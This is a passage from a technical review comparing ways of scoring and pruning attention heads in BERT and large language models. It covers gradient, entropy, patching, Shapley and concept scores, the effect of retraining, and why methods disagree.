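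Removing the same heads can cause a small loss on one kind of test and a large loss on another. Removing an eighth of the heads in Qwen3-4B, chosen by sink score, lowered the multiple-choice average only from 64.9% to 64.3%, but lowered accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 86.1% to 31.7%.

### Lower layers or higher layers?

Methods can also disagree about which part of the network to prune. Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, combined the gradient score with attention entropy in a score they call HIES:

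$$\mathrm{HIES}(h) = \alpha\,\hat I_{\text{grad}}(h) + (1-\alpha)\big(1-\hat H(h)\big)$$

The hats mark quantities rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A head scores high if the loss is sensitive to it or if its attention is concentrated, and the lowest-scoring heads are removed first.

Choi and colleagues mapped the heads removed from BERT for CoLA, a task that asks whether a sentence is grammatical. When they removed 30% to 50% of the heads, those chosen by the gradient score were mainly in the lower layers, while those chosen by HIES were spread over the whole network. They don't report the overlap between the two sets. With 30% of the heads removed, BERT scored 73.2 using the gradient score and 75.0 using HIES, compared with 76.7 when intact. With 50% removed, it scored 59.5 and 68.5. HIES has an advantage here because they tune its parameter $\alpha$ for each task and pruning level, while the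 gradient score has nothing to tune.

Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, argue the opposite, that heads in the higher layers of large language models are more dispensable than those in the lower layers. To prune a layer, they remove the queries and keys of all its heads but keep the values and the output projection, so each token passes on its own value instead of collecting information from other tokens. They then multiply the result by a factor between 0 and 1, chosen for each layer by testing which factor gives the lowest perplexity.

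Pruning the top eight layers of Llama-3.1-8B in this way, which affects a quarter of its heads, lowered the model's average score on five text-generation tasks from 43.1% to 31.1%. Four methods that spread the removed heads over more layers averaged 12.6% to 20.6%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of which layers are pruned, because those four methods also delete the heads' values and have no rescaling factor. A fairer test would apply the same change to lower layers.

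They argue theoretically that token vectors become nearly parallel in higher layers. The keys then all match a query about equally well, so attention becomes uniform and the head merely averages over the tokens. But Sok and colleagues found that heads in the deeper layers of Llama-3.1-8B tend to focus on the first token, and that the nearly uniform heads in Gemma-3-4B are mostly in lower layers. Heads of either kind may do little for the model, but uniform attention doesn't seem to explain why deeper heads would do little in these two models.

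Other evidence also suggests that large language models depend heavily on their early layers. Sok and colleagues removed four blocks from Gemma-3-4B, keeping the first and last blocks in place. Perplexity rose from 10 to 46 when they removed late blocks, and to more than 50,000 when they removed early ones. These blocks include feed-forward networks, so the result isn't only about heads.

Studies of BERT also disagree, so the difference between BERT and large language models can't fully explain the conflict. Li and colleagues learned which heads to keep while training BERT on MNLI. Their method removed heads from the top three layers first and mostly kept those in layers 3 to 7. They also cite *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020), where the last heads removed tended to be in the early and middle layers. That paper builds on the gradient score of Michel and colleagues,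 so even the type of score may not explain why Choi and colleagues found the reverse.

Normalising scores within each layer is a plausible explanation for the conflict. Michel and colleagues do this, so in a layer of 12 heads at least one must score 0.29 or more, however small the raw gradients are. This makes it hard to remove all of a layer's heads early on. Choi and colleagues seem to rescale over the whole model, which keeps the differences between layers. If gradients are smaller in BERT's lower layers, their method would remove those heads first. The tasks also differ, and Li and colleagues trained the weights as well. Ranking the heads of one fine-tuned BERT with and without normalisation within layers would show how much of the conflict comes from that choice.

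### Scores that go stale

A score computed on the intact model can become wrong as soon as the first head is removed. In the earlier three-head example, A and B both have a removal score of 0 because each can replace the other, and C scores 0.3. But once A is removed, B's score rises to 1. Someone who recomputes the scores then will delete C next and lose 0.3, instead of deleting B and losing 1.

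Guo and Sheridan designed Greedy-Gnorm to avoid this problem. It removes the lowest-scoring head, recomputes all the scores and repeats. The score multiplies the sizes of three gradients, those for the head's query, key and value weights:

$$S(h) = \|\nabla W_Q^h\| \cdot \|\nabla W_K^h\| \cdot \|\nabla W_V^h\|$$

Each factor is an average over example sentences. The method takes gradients of the size of the model's output, not of the loss, so the score doesn't depend on whether the model's answers are correct. It needs a new round of gradients for each head it removes, so ranking every head takes 144 rounds for BERT and would take 5,120 for Llama-3.1-70B.

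On a task that classifies the sentiment of financial texts, Greedy-Gnorm removed about 80% of BERT's heads, and accuracy fell from 96.8% to 90.1%. It did better than attention entropy on all four models that Guo and Sheridan tested. But they computed entropy only once, so the two methods differ both in what they measure and in whether they update the scores. The paper doesn't test Greedy-Gnorm with fixed scores, so it doesn't show how much the updates help. It does show that removing one head changes the gradients in other layers, but the gradients can change without changing the ranking of the heads.

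Recomputing the scores doesn't always find the best set of heads. In the earlier example, head P does a rough version of what Q and R do better together. A method that removes one head at a time deletes P first, because this doesn't lower performance. It then has to delete Q or R and ends with a performance of 5, although keeping P would have given 6.

Li and colleagues avoid these one-way decisions by fixing in advance how many heads to keep and learning a weight for each head. During training, they add random noise to the weights and partly open the gates of the heads with the highest noisy weights. They gradually sharpen the gates until each is almost fully open or closed, so the method can try many combinations of heads before settling on one.

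One test compared learned head weights with gradient scores that were recomputed as heads were removed, while the model's own weights stayed frozen. With 24 of BERT's 144 heads left, accuracy on MNLI was above 70% with the learned head weights and below 50% with the gradient scores. In a translation model with 24 of 72 heads left, BLEU was above 20 with the learned head weights and about zero with the gradient scores. Because the model's own weights were frozen, retraining can't explain the gap, so it must come from which heads each method kept.

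### Random pruning and retraining

A pruning method should at least do better than removing heads at random. Choi and colleagues included random removal as a baseline in their tests on BERT, which scores an average of 86.8 on eight language tasks before any heads are removed.

| Heads removed | Random | Gradient score | HIES | Smallest weights first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.7 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 72.4 |
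| 30% | 79.6 | 84.5 | 85.2 | 66.9 |
| 50% | 69.8 | 79.5 | 81.4 | 63.2 |

Removing a random 10% of the heads lowers performance by only 1.1 points, which leaves little room for any ranking to do better. Light pruning is therefore a weak test of an importance score. Guo and Sheridan likewise found that the gap between their method and random removal widened as they removed more heads.

Removing the heads with the smallest weights did worse than random removal at every pruning level. Choi and colleagues also tried removing the heads with the most concentrated attention first, which did slightly better than random removal at 10%, with a score of 86.0, but worse at 30% and 50%. Concentrated heads seem to matter somewhat more than average in BERT, but not enough for the difference to show up under light pruning.

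Retraining can shrink these differences a lot. Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, removed random heads from BERT and then fine-tuned it for ten epochs. Four of their tasks also appear in the tests by Choi and colleagues, and the intact model averages about 89.9% on them in both papers. With a random half of its heads removed, BERT averages 89.0% after Budhraja and colleagues' fine-tuning, but 70.0% in the tests by Choi and colleagues, who don't appear to retrain it. Using the gradient order to choose which half to remove, without retraining, gives 83.6%. On these tasks, removing random heads and retraining works better than removing heads in gradient order without retraining.

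Budhraja and colleagues also tested whether it helps to keep the heads that earlier work considered important. They removed heads from a translation model with 144 heads, mostly from the supposedly unimportant layers in one version and mostly from the supposedly important ones in the other. After 30 epochs of fine-tuning, pruning mostly the unimportant layers gave better translations at three of five pruning levels and worse ones at the other two, with no difference larger than 0.4 BLEU.

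The kind of attention also mattered less after retraining. Without retraining, Michel and colleagues found that translation quality collapsed once they removed more than 60% of the heads that connect the decoder to the encoder, while removing other heads did much less harm. Budhraja and colleagues found no consistent difference between the kinds of head after fine-tuning. This fits Wen and colleagues' distinction between a head's importance when the other heads are fixed and its importance when they can adapt.

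Some differences between layers remained after retraining. When Budhraja and colleagues removed whole layers of attention from BERT, they found no preference between removing top layers and removing bottom layers. But removing middle layers was worse than removing the same number split between top and bottom in 14 of 16 comparisons.

They tested importance by location and chose the heads within each layer at random, so their results don't show that rankings are useless once a model is retrained. Liu and Chen, by contrast, used scores for individual heads, and masked heads in BART while fine-tuning it to summarise dialogues. They concluded that the gradient score still indicated how much a head contributed, whether they pruned during training or afterwards.

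## Do the methods measure one kind of importance or several?

The methods measure several kinds of importance, but some methods measure the same kind. Attribution patching estimates the result of activation patching, so when the two disagree, attribution patching is wrong. But a Shapley value and an ablation score can both be exact and still rank heads differently, as they did for heads A, B and C, because they measure different kinds of importance.

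### Six questions

| Question | Scores that address it |
|---|---|
| How much does a slight change in the head's output change the loss? | Gradient score |
| How much worse is the model if it loses only this head? | Single-head ablation, removal patching |
| Can this head's output restore the answer in a corrupted run? | Restoration patching |
| How much does the head add on average, over many sets of other heads? | Shapley values and, roughly, EAP-IG |
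| Does the head belong to a small set that can do the task? | Learned gates |
| Where does the head attend, and how much does it write? | Entropy, confidence, output length |

The gradient score answers the first question exactly, but researchers mostly use it as an estimate for the second.

The first five questions would lead to the same ranking if each head added a fixed amount to performance, scaled by how far its mask is open, regardless of the other heads. A head's slope, removal score, restoration score and Shapley value would then all equal that amount, and its gate would stay open if the amount exceeded the penalty. Exact versions of these scores disagree when a head's effect depends on the other heads or isn't proportional to how far its own mask is open. Attention entropy could differ from the other scores even in this model, because it doesn't depend on what the head adds.

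The second question has two versions, because the other heads can either stay fixed or adapt to the loss of a head. Wen and colleagues prefer the version in which they adapt. The fifth question may have no single answer. Sheng and Fu argue that more than one circuit can preserve the same behaviour.

### How to tell noise from a different question

If two methods give noisy estimates of the same quantity, their rankings should become more similar as the data grow. Methods that measure different quantities can still rank heads differently, even when each method's own ranking barely changes on new data.

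However, a method's agreement with itself across samples or seeds isn't conclusive. A gradient estimate can be wrong in the same way on every sample, and gates fitted with different seeds can differ because the model contains several good sets of heads.

A crossover is stronger evidence that two methods measure different kinds of importance. In a crossover, one method's top heads matter more on one test, and the other method's top heads matter more on another. If both methods estimated the same quantity and one was more accurate, its top heads should matter more on both tests.

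### Brain, concept and patching scores

Pinier and colleagues compared three scores designed to measure different things, on a task of completing patterns such as AAABAAA. One, the patching score, measures how well a head's output restores the right answer. Another, the concept score, measures whether a head's outputs are similar for prompts with the same pattern, even if the prompts use different words, symbols or answer formats. It is the Spearman correlation, across pairs of prompts, between the similarity of the head's outputs and whether the prompts share a pattern (1 if they do, 0 if they don't).

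The brain score compares a head's outputs with human brain activity. Volunteers completed the same patterns of icons while electrodes recorded their brain activity each time their eyes settled on an icon. The eight patterns form 28 pairs, and a head has a high brain score if the pairs that differ most in its outputs also differ most in the responses recorded at the front of the scalp.

Over all heads, the Spearman correlation between the brain and patching scores averaged 0.017 across 17 models and never exceeded 0.077. The correlation between the brain and concept scores averaged 0.10 but ranged from −0.20 to 0.33. It was positive in every Llama model and negative in every instruction-tuned Qwen model.

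Noise in the scores is unlikely to hide a strong link between brain and patching scores. Even if both sets of scores had a reliability of 0.2, correcting for noise would raise the average correlation to only 0.09. However, the brain scores for all 17 models rely on the same human recordings, so errors in those recordings wouldn't average out across models.

Pinier and colleagues also zeroed heads from highest to lowest on each score and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing random heads.

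| Order of removal | Largest average loss beyond random removal | Heads removed at that point | Models with more damage than random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching score | 42.6 points | 12.5% | 17 of 17 |
| Concept score | 20.7 points | 19.5% | 17 of 17 |
| Brain score | 12.8 points | 24.5% | 15 of 17 |

The last column averages the damage over the first 30% of heads removed. Removing heads by brain score did more damage than random removal in most models, although the score hardly correlates with patching effects. One possible reason is that the correlation covers all heads, most of which have patching effects close to zero. Another is that the random sets didn't match the brain-ranked sets by layer, so the brain score may tend to be higher in layers that matter more.

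This table doesn't establish that the scores measure different kinds of importance. Removing heads chosen by a poor estimate of causal importance would also do less damage than removing heads chosen by a good one, so the brain score could in principle be a very noisy version of the patching score.

Another result is harder to explain by noise. Many heads with high brain scores attend mostly to the symbol that appears only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. Pinier and colleagues call these novelty heads and ranked all heads by how closely they match this profile. After they removed the 800 highest-ranked heads from Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy was still 63.5%, compared with 71.5% for the intact model. Removing 800 random heads typically left accuracy below 50%. If the ranking were pure noise, removing its top heads would do as much damage as removing random ones, and if it were a noisy estimate of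 importance, removing them would do more. It did less, so the ranking must measure something else. The heads with the highest patching scores attend to the same symbol on the same patterns, so we can't tell from what a head attends to whether the model uses its output.

### Heads that carry a concept and heads that produce the answer

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) introduces the concept score and compares it with activation patching on relations such as antonyms and plurals. The two methods' top-20 lists shared between zero and four heads across four Llama and Qwen models, with none shared in Llama-3.1-70B. The top-100 lists shared 6 heads in Llama-3.1-70B and 28 in Llama-3.1-8B, about three times the chance level in both. The heads that the two methods rank highly are in similar layers, which could explain some of this overlap.

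Opiełka and colleagues then tested each set of top heads by summing the heads' outputs on antonym prompts and adding the sum to the residual stream of a different prompt. They call the sum a function vector if they chose the heads by patching, and a concept vector if they chose them by concept score. The new prompt mixed antonym examples with English–French translation examples and ended with "salty". Without the added vector, the model gave a French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%.

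| Prompts that supplied the vector | Largest gain with the function vector | Largest gain with the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet", 56 points | "sweet", 49 points |
| French, open-ended | Start of a French word, 31 points | "sweet", 54 points |
| English, multiple choice | Opening bracket, 53 points | "sweet", 35 points |

The function vector had the larger effect when the two formats matched, but when they differed it carried over the language or layout of its source. The concept vector still steered the model towards "sweet". This is one example from one model, but across seven relations and four models, function vectors generally had larger effects when the formats matched, and concept vectors were more consistent when they didn't. Each kind of vector had an advantage in a different condition, so it's hard to see either set as a less accurate version of the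 other.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found another crossover in 12 models with up to seven billion parameters. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, and researchers had credited it to two kinds of head.

An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that came after it. To score this, Yin and Steinhardt repeated a random sequence of 50 tokens, $r_1 \ldots r_{50}$, and added up each head's attention from every repeated token $r'_i$ to the token that followed its first occurrence:

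$$S_{\text{ind}}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} \alpha^h_{\,r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

They divided this by the total attention to get a value between 0 and 1.

A function-vector head carries information about which task the examples demonstrate. Yin and Steinhardt scored heads on this by restoration patching. They shuffled the answers among the examples in a prompt, then measured how much patching in a head's average output from intact prompts restored the right answer.

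In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by one score had no head in common with the top 2% by the other. In the remaining five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. Four of the models have at most 144 heads, so their lists contain no more than three. These four must be among the seven with no overlap, because one shared head would be an overlap of at least 33%. Having no overlap is less striking when the lists are this short, since two random lists of three heads out of 144 would share none 94% of the time.

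The scores are also related. In most of the models, the top function-vector heads averaged around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and the top induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is a rank of about 50 to 100, which is well above average but outside a top list of 20. Training may explain part of this relationship. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No induction head showed the reverse change.

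To find out which heads matter, Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of up to 20% of heads with their means. They then measured the model's accuracy on prompts with ten worked examples, and how much better it predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which earlier work had used as a measure of in-context learning. Because a head's induction and function-vector scores are related, they left the top 2% of function-vector heads intact when removing induction heads, and did the same for the top 2% of induction heads when removing function-vector heads.

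Removing function-vector heads substantially lowered accuracy on tasks demonstrated with worked examples. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads had about the same effect as removing random ones. On the other measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank in larger models.

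The first half of this crossover is partly a result of how the heads were scored, because the function-vector score and the test both use prompts with worked examples, although Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks for each. The second half doesn't come from a similar overlap, because the induction score uses random tokens and the test uses ordinary text. Both tests ablate heads, so the order of importance changed only because the measure of performance did.

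In an earlier comparison, Bansal and colleagues found that induction heads in OPT-66B overlap with the heads that have high gradient scores on 14 tasks, and took this as a sign that induction heads support more sophisticated kinds of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that such findings may come from heads that have both high induction scores and high function vector scores, though they didn't test OPT-66B.

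### Three definitions of a retrieval head

Even scores that share a name can select different heads. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, compared three ways of finding retrieval heads, which locate relevant passages in a long prompt. NIAH, short for "needle in a haystack", selects heads that take part in copying a passage from a long text. QR scores a head by $s(d^+)$, the attention it pays from the query to the relevant document. Their own score, CoRe, also counts attention to irrelevant documents $d_i^-$ against the head:

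$$S_{\text{CoRe}}(h) = \frac{e^{s(d^+)/t}}{e^{s(d^+)/t} + \sum_i e^{s(d_i^-)/t}}$$

The constant $t$ controls how sharply the CoRe score separates documents. Suppose one head gives 0.30 of its attention to the relevant document and 0.25 to an irrelevant one, while another head gives them 0.10 and 0.01. QR ranks the first head higher, but CoRe with $t = 0.1$ ranks the second higher, by 0.71 to 0.62.

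| Heads in common | Llama-3.1-8B, top 8 | Llama-3.1-8B, top 32 | Mistral 7B, top 8 | Mistral 7B, top 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoRe and QR | 3 | 27 | 2 | 25 |
| CoRe and NIAH | 0 | 16 | 2 | 19 |
| QR and NIAH | 1 | Not reported | 1 | Not reported |

Sampling noise in CoRe can't explain the small overlaps in the top eight. When Tran and colleagues computed CoRe for Llama-3.1-8B on two separate samples of 1,000 questions, the top-eight lists shared an average of 7.3 heads. They also computed lists from questions about biomedicine, finance and fact-checking, and any two of the lists shared at least six heads. They don't report the same check for QR or NIAH. QR scores are closer together near the top, so its list may be less stable.

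The top-32 lists from CoRe and QR contain nearly the same heads and differ mainly in which ones rank highest. By contrast, attribution and activation patching in Llama-3.1-70B agreed on the top heads and disagreed about the rest.

The difference between the definitions matters most when irrelevant documents resemble the relevant one. Tran and colleagues used each definition's top eight heads in Llama-3.1-8B to rank search results. On a standard measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 100, CoRe averaged 52.1 over 15 datasets, QR 51.3 and NIAH 50.0. On a dataset of near-duplicate questions, CoRe scored 82.3 and QR 74.6. These tests used the heads' attention without removing any heads, so they don't show which ones the model itself needs.

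### Is agreement evidence that a ranking is right?

If the methods measure different kinds of importance, a low correlation between two of them doesn't mean that either is wrong. Neely, Schouten and colleagues made this argument in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) about methods that rank the words in a model's input. Some researchers had dismissed attention weights as explanations because they correlated poorly with other importance scores. Neely and colleagues found that the other scores didn't correlate well with each other either.

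In DistilBERT, a small transformer, methods correlated moderately only when their implementations were closely related. Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients, and their Kendall correlation was 0.39 to 0.55 across five datasets. Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, and their correlation was 0.45 to 0.60. But Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which both approximate Shapley values, correlated at only 0.04 to 0.18.

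That last result supports the other reading, that methods disagree because they estimate the same quantity badly. On sentences from film reviews, the two approximations had a correlation of 0.81 in a BiLSTM, an older kind of network, but 0.04 in DistilBERT. A low correlation therefore doesn't prove that two methods measure different things. Two methods may also correlate highly only because they share code.

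Neely and colleagues also object that testing methods by their agreement assumes one ideal ranking, when many plausible ones may exist. In one of their examples, almost every method highlighted the word "technically", but the average correlation between the methods' full rankings was 0.01.

Agreement between methods can still be evidence that a head matters, depending on whether the methods make the same mistakes. Suppose 5% of heads matter, and each of two methods picks 90% of those and 5% of the others. Only 49% of the heads that one method picks matter. Of the heads that both pick, 94% matter if the methods make their mistakes independently, but still only 49% if they make the same mistakes.

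Agreement between two methods about a head's importance is most informative when the methods fail in different ways. The gradient score and single-head ablation can both give zero to each of two interchangeable heads, so their agreement that a head is unimportant doesn't rule out that another head can do the same job. Agreement between ablation and a score based on attention would be more surprising, and so more informative.

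Neely and colleagues' objection also doesn't apply when one method is meant to estimate the other, as attribution patching is meant to estimate activation patching.

### What an attribution can't guarantee

Even an exact score can mislead someone who uses it to answer a different question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) proves a version of this for scores with two popular properties, completeness and linearity, which Shapley values and integrated gradients both have. A score is complete if the values for all inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the value it would get from its own function alone.

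The theorem concerns how a model responds to changes in one input near its current value. For any two candidate responses, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one model with each response and the same attribution. A test that sees only the attribution can't tell them apart, so in the worst case

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

which is no better than guessing. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a response that is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out.

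An attribution of zero doesn't mean that the input has no effect. For example, suppose performance is 0.5 with a head's mask closed, 0.9 with it half open and 0.5 with it fully open. Integrated gradients from closed to open give the head an attribution of zero, but halving its output would raise performance by 0.4. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient, by contrast, always detects whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change.

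Shapley values and integrated gradients may still be useful for ranking heads despite the theorem, which covers the worst case over many possible models and requires the baseline to lie outside the range of changes in question. Removing a head completely takes it to a baseline of zero, so the theorem doesn't cover that case. In the example, the attribution of zero correctly predicts that complete removal changes nothing, but EAP-IG, which fades all heads together, doesn't guarantee this.

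The problem also appears in practice for model inputs. On ordinary tabular and image datasets, Bilodeau and colleagues found that Shapley values and integrated gradients were little better than guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output. Simpler local methods, including the gradient, sometimes did better on tabular data but not on images.

One recommendation is to define the task first and then query the model directly, many times if necessary. For example, to find out whether a model can do without a particular set of 20 attention heads, a researcher can remove all 20 together and measure the effect.
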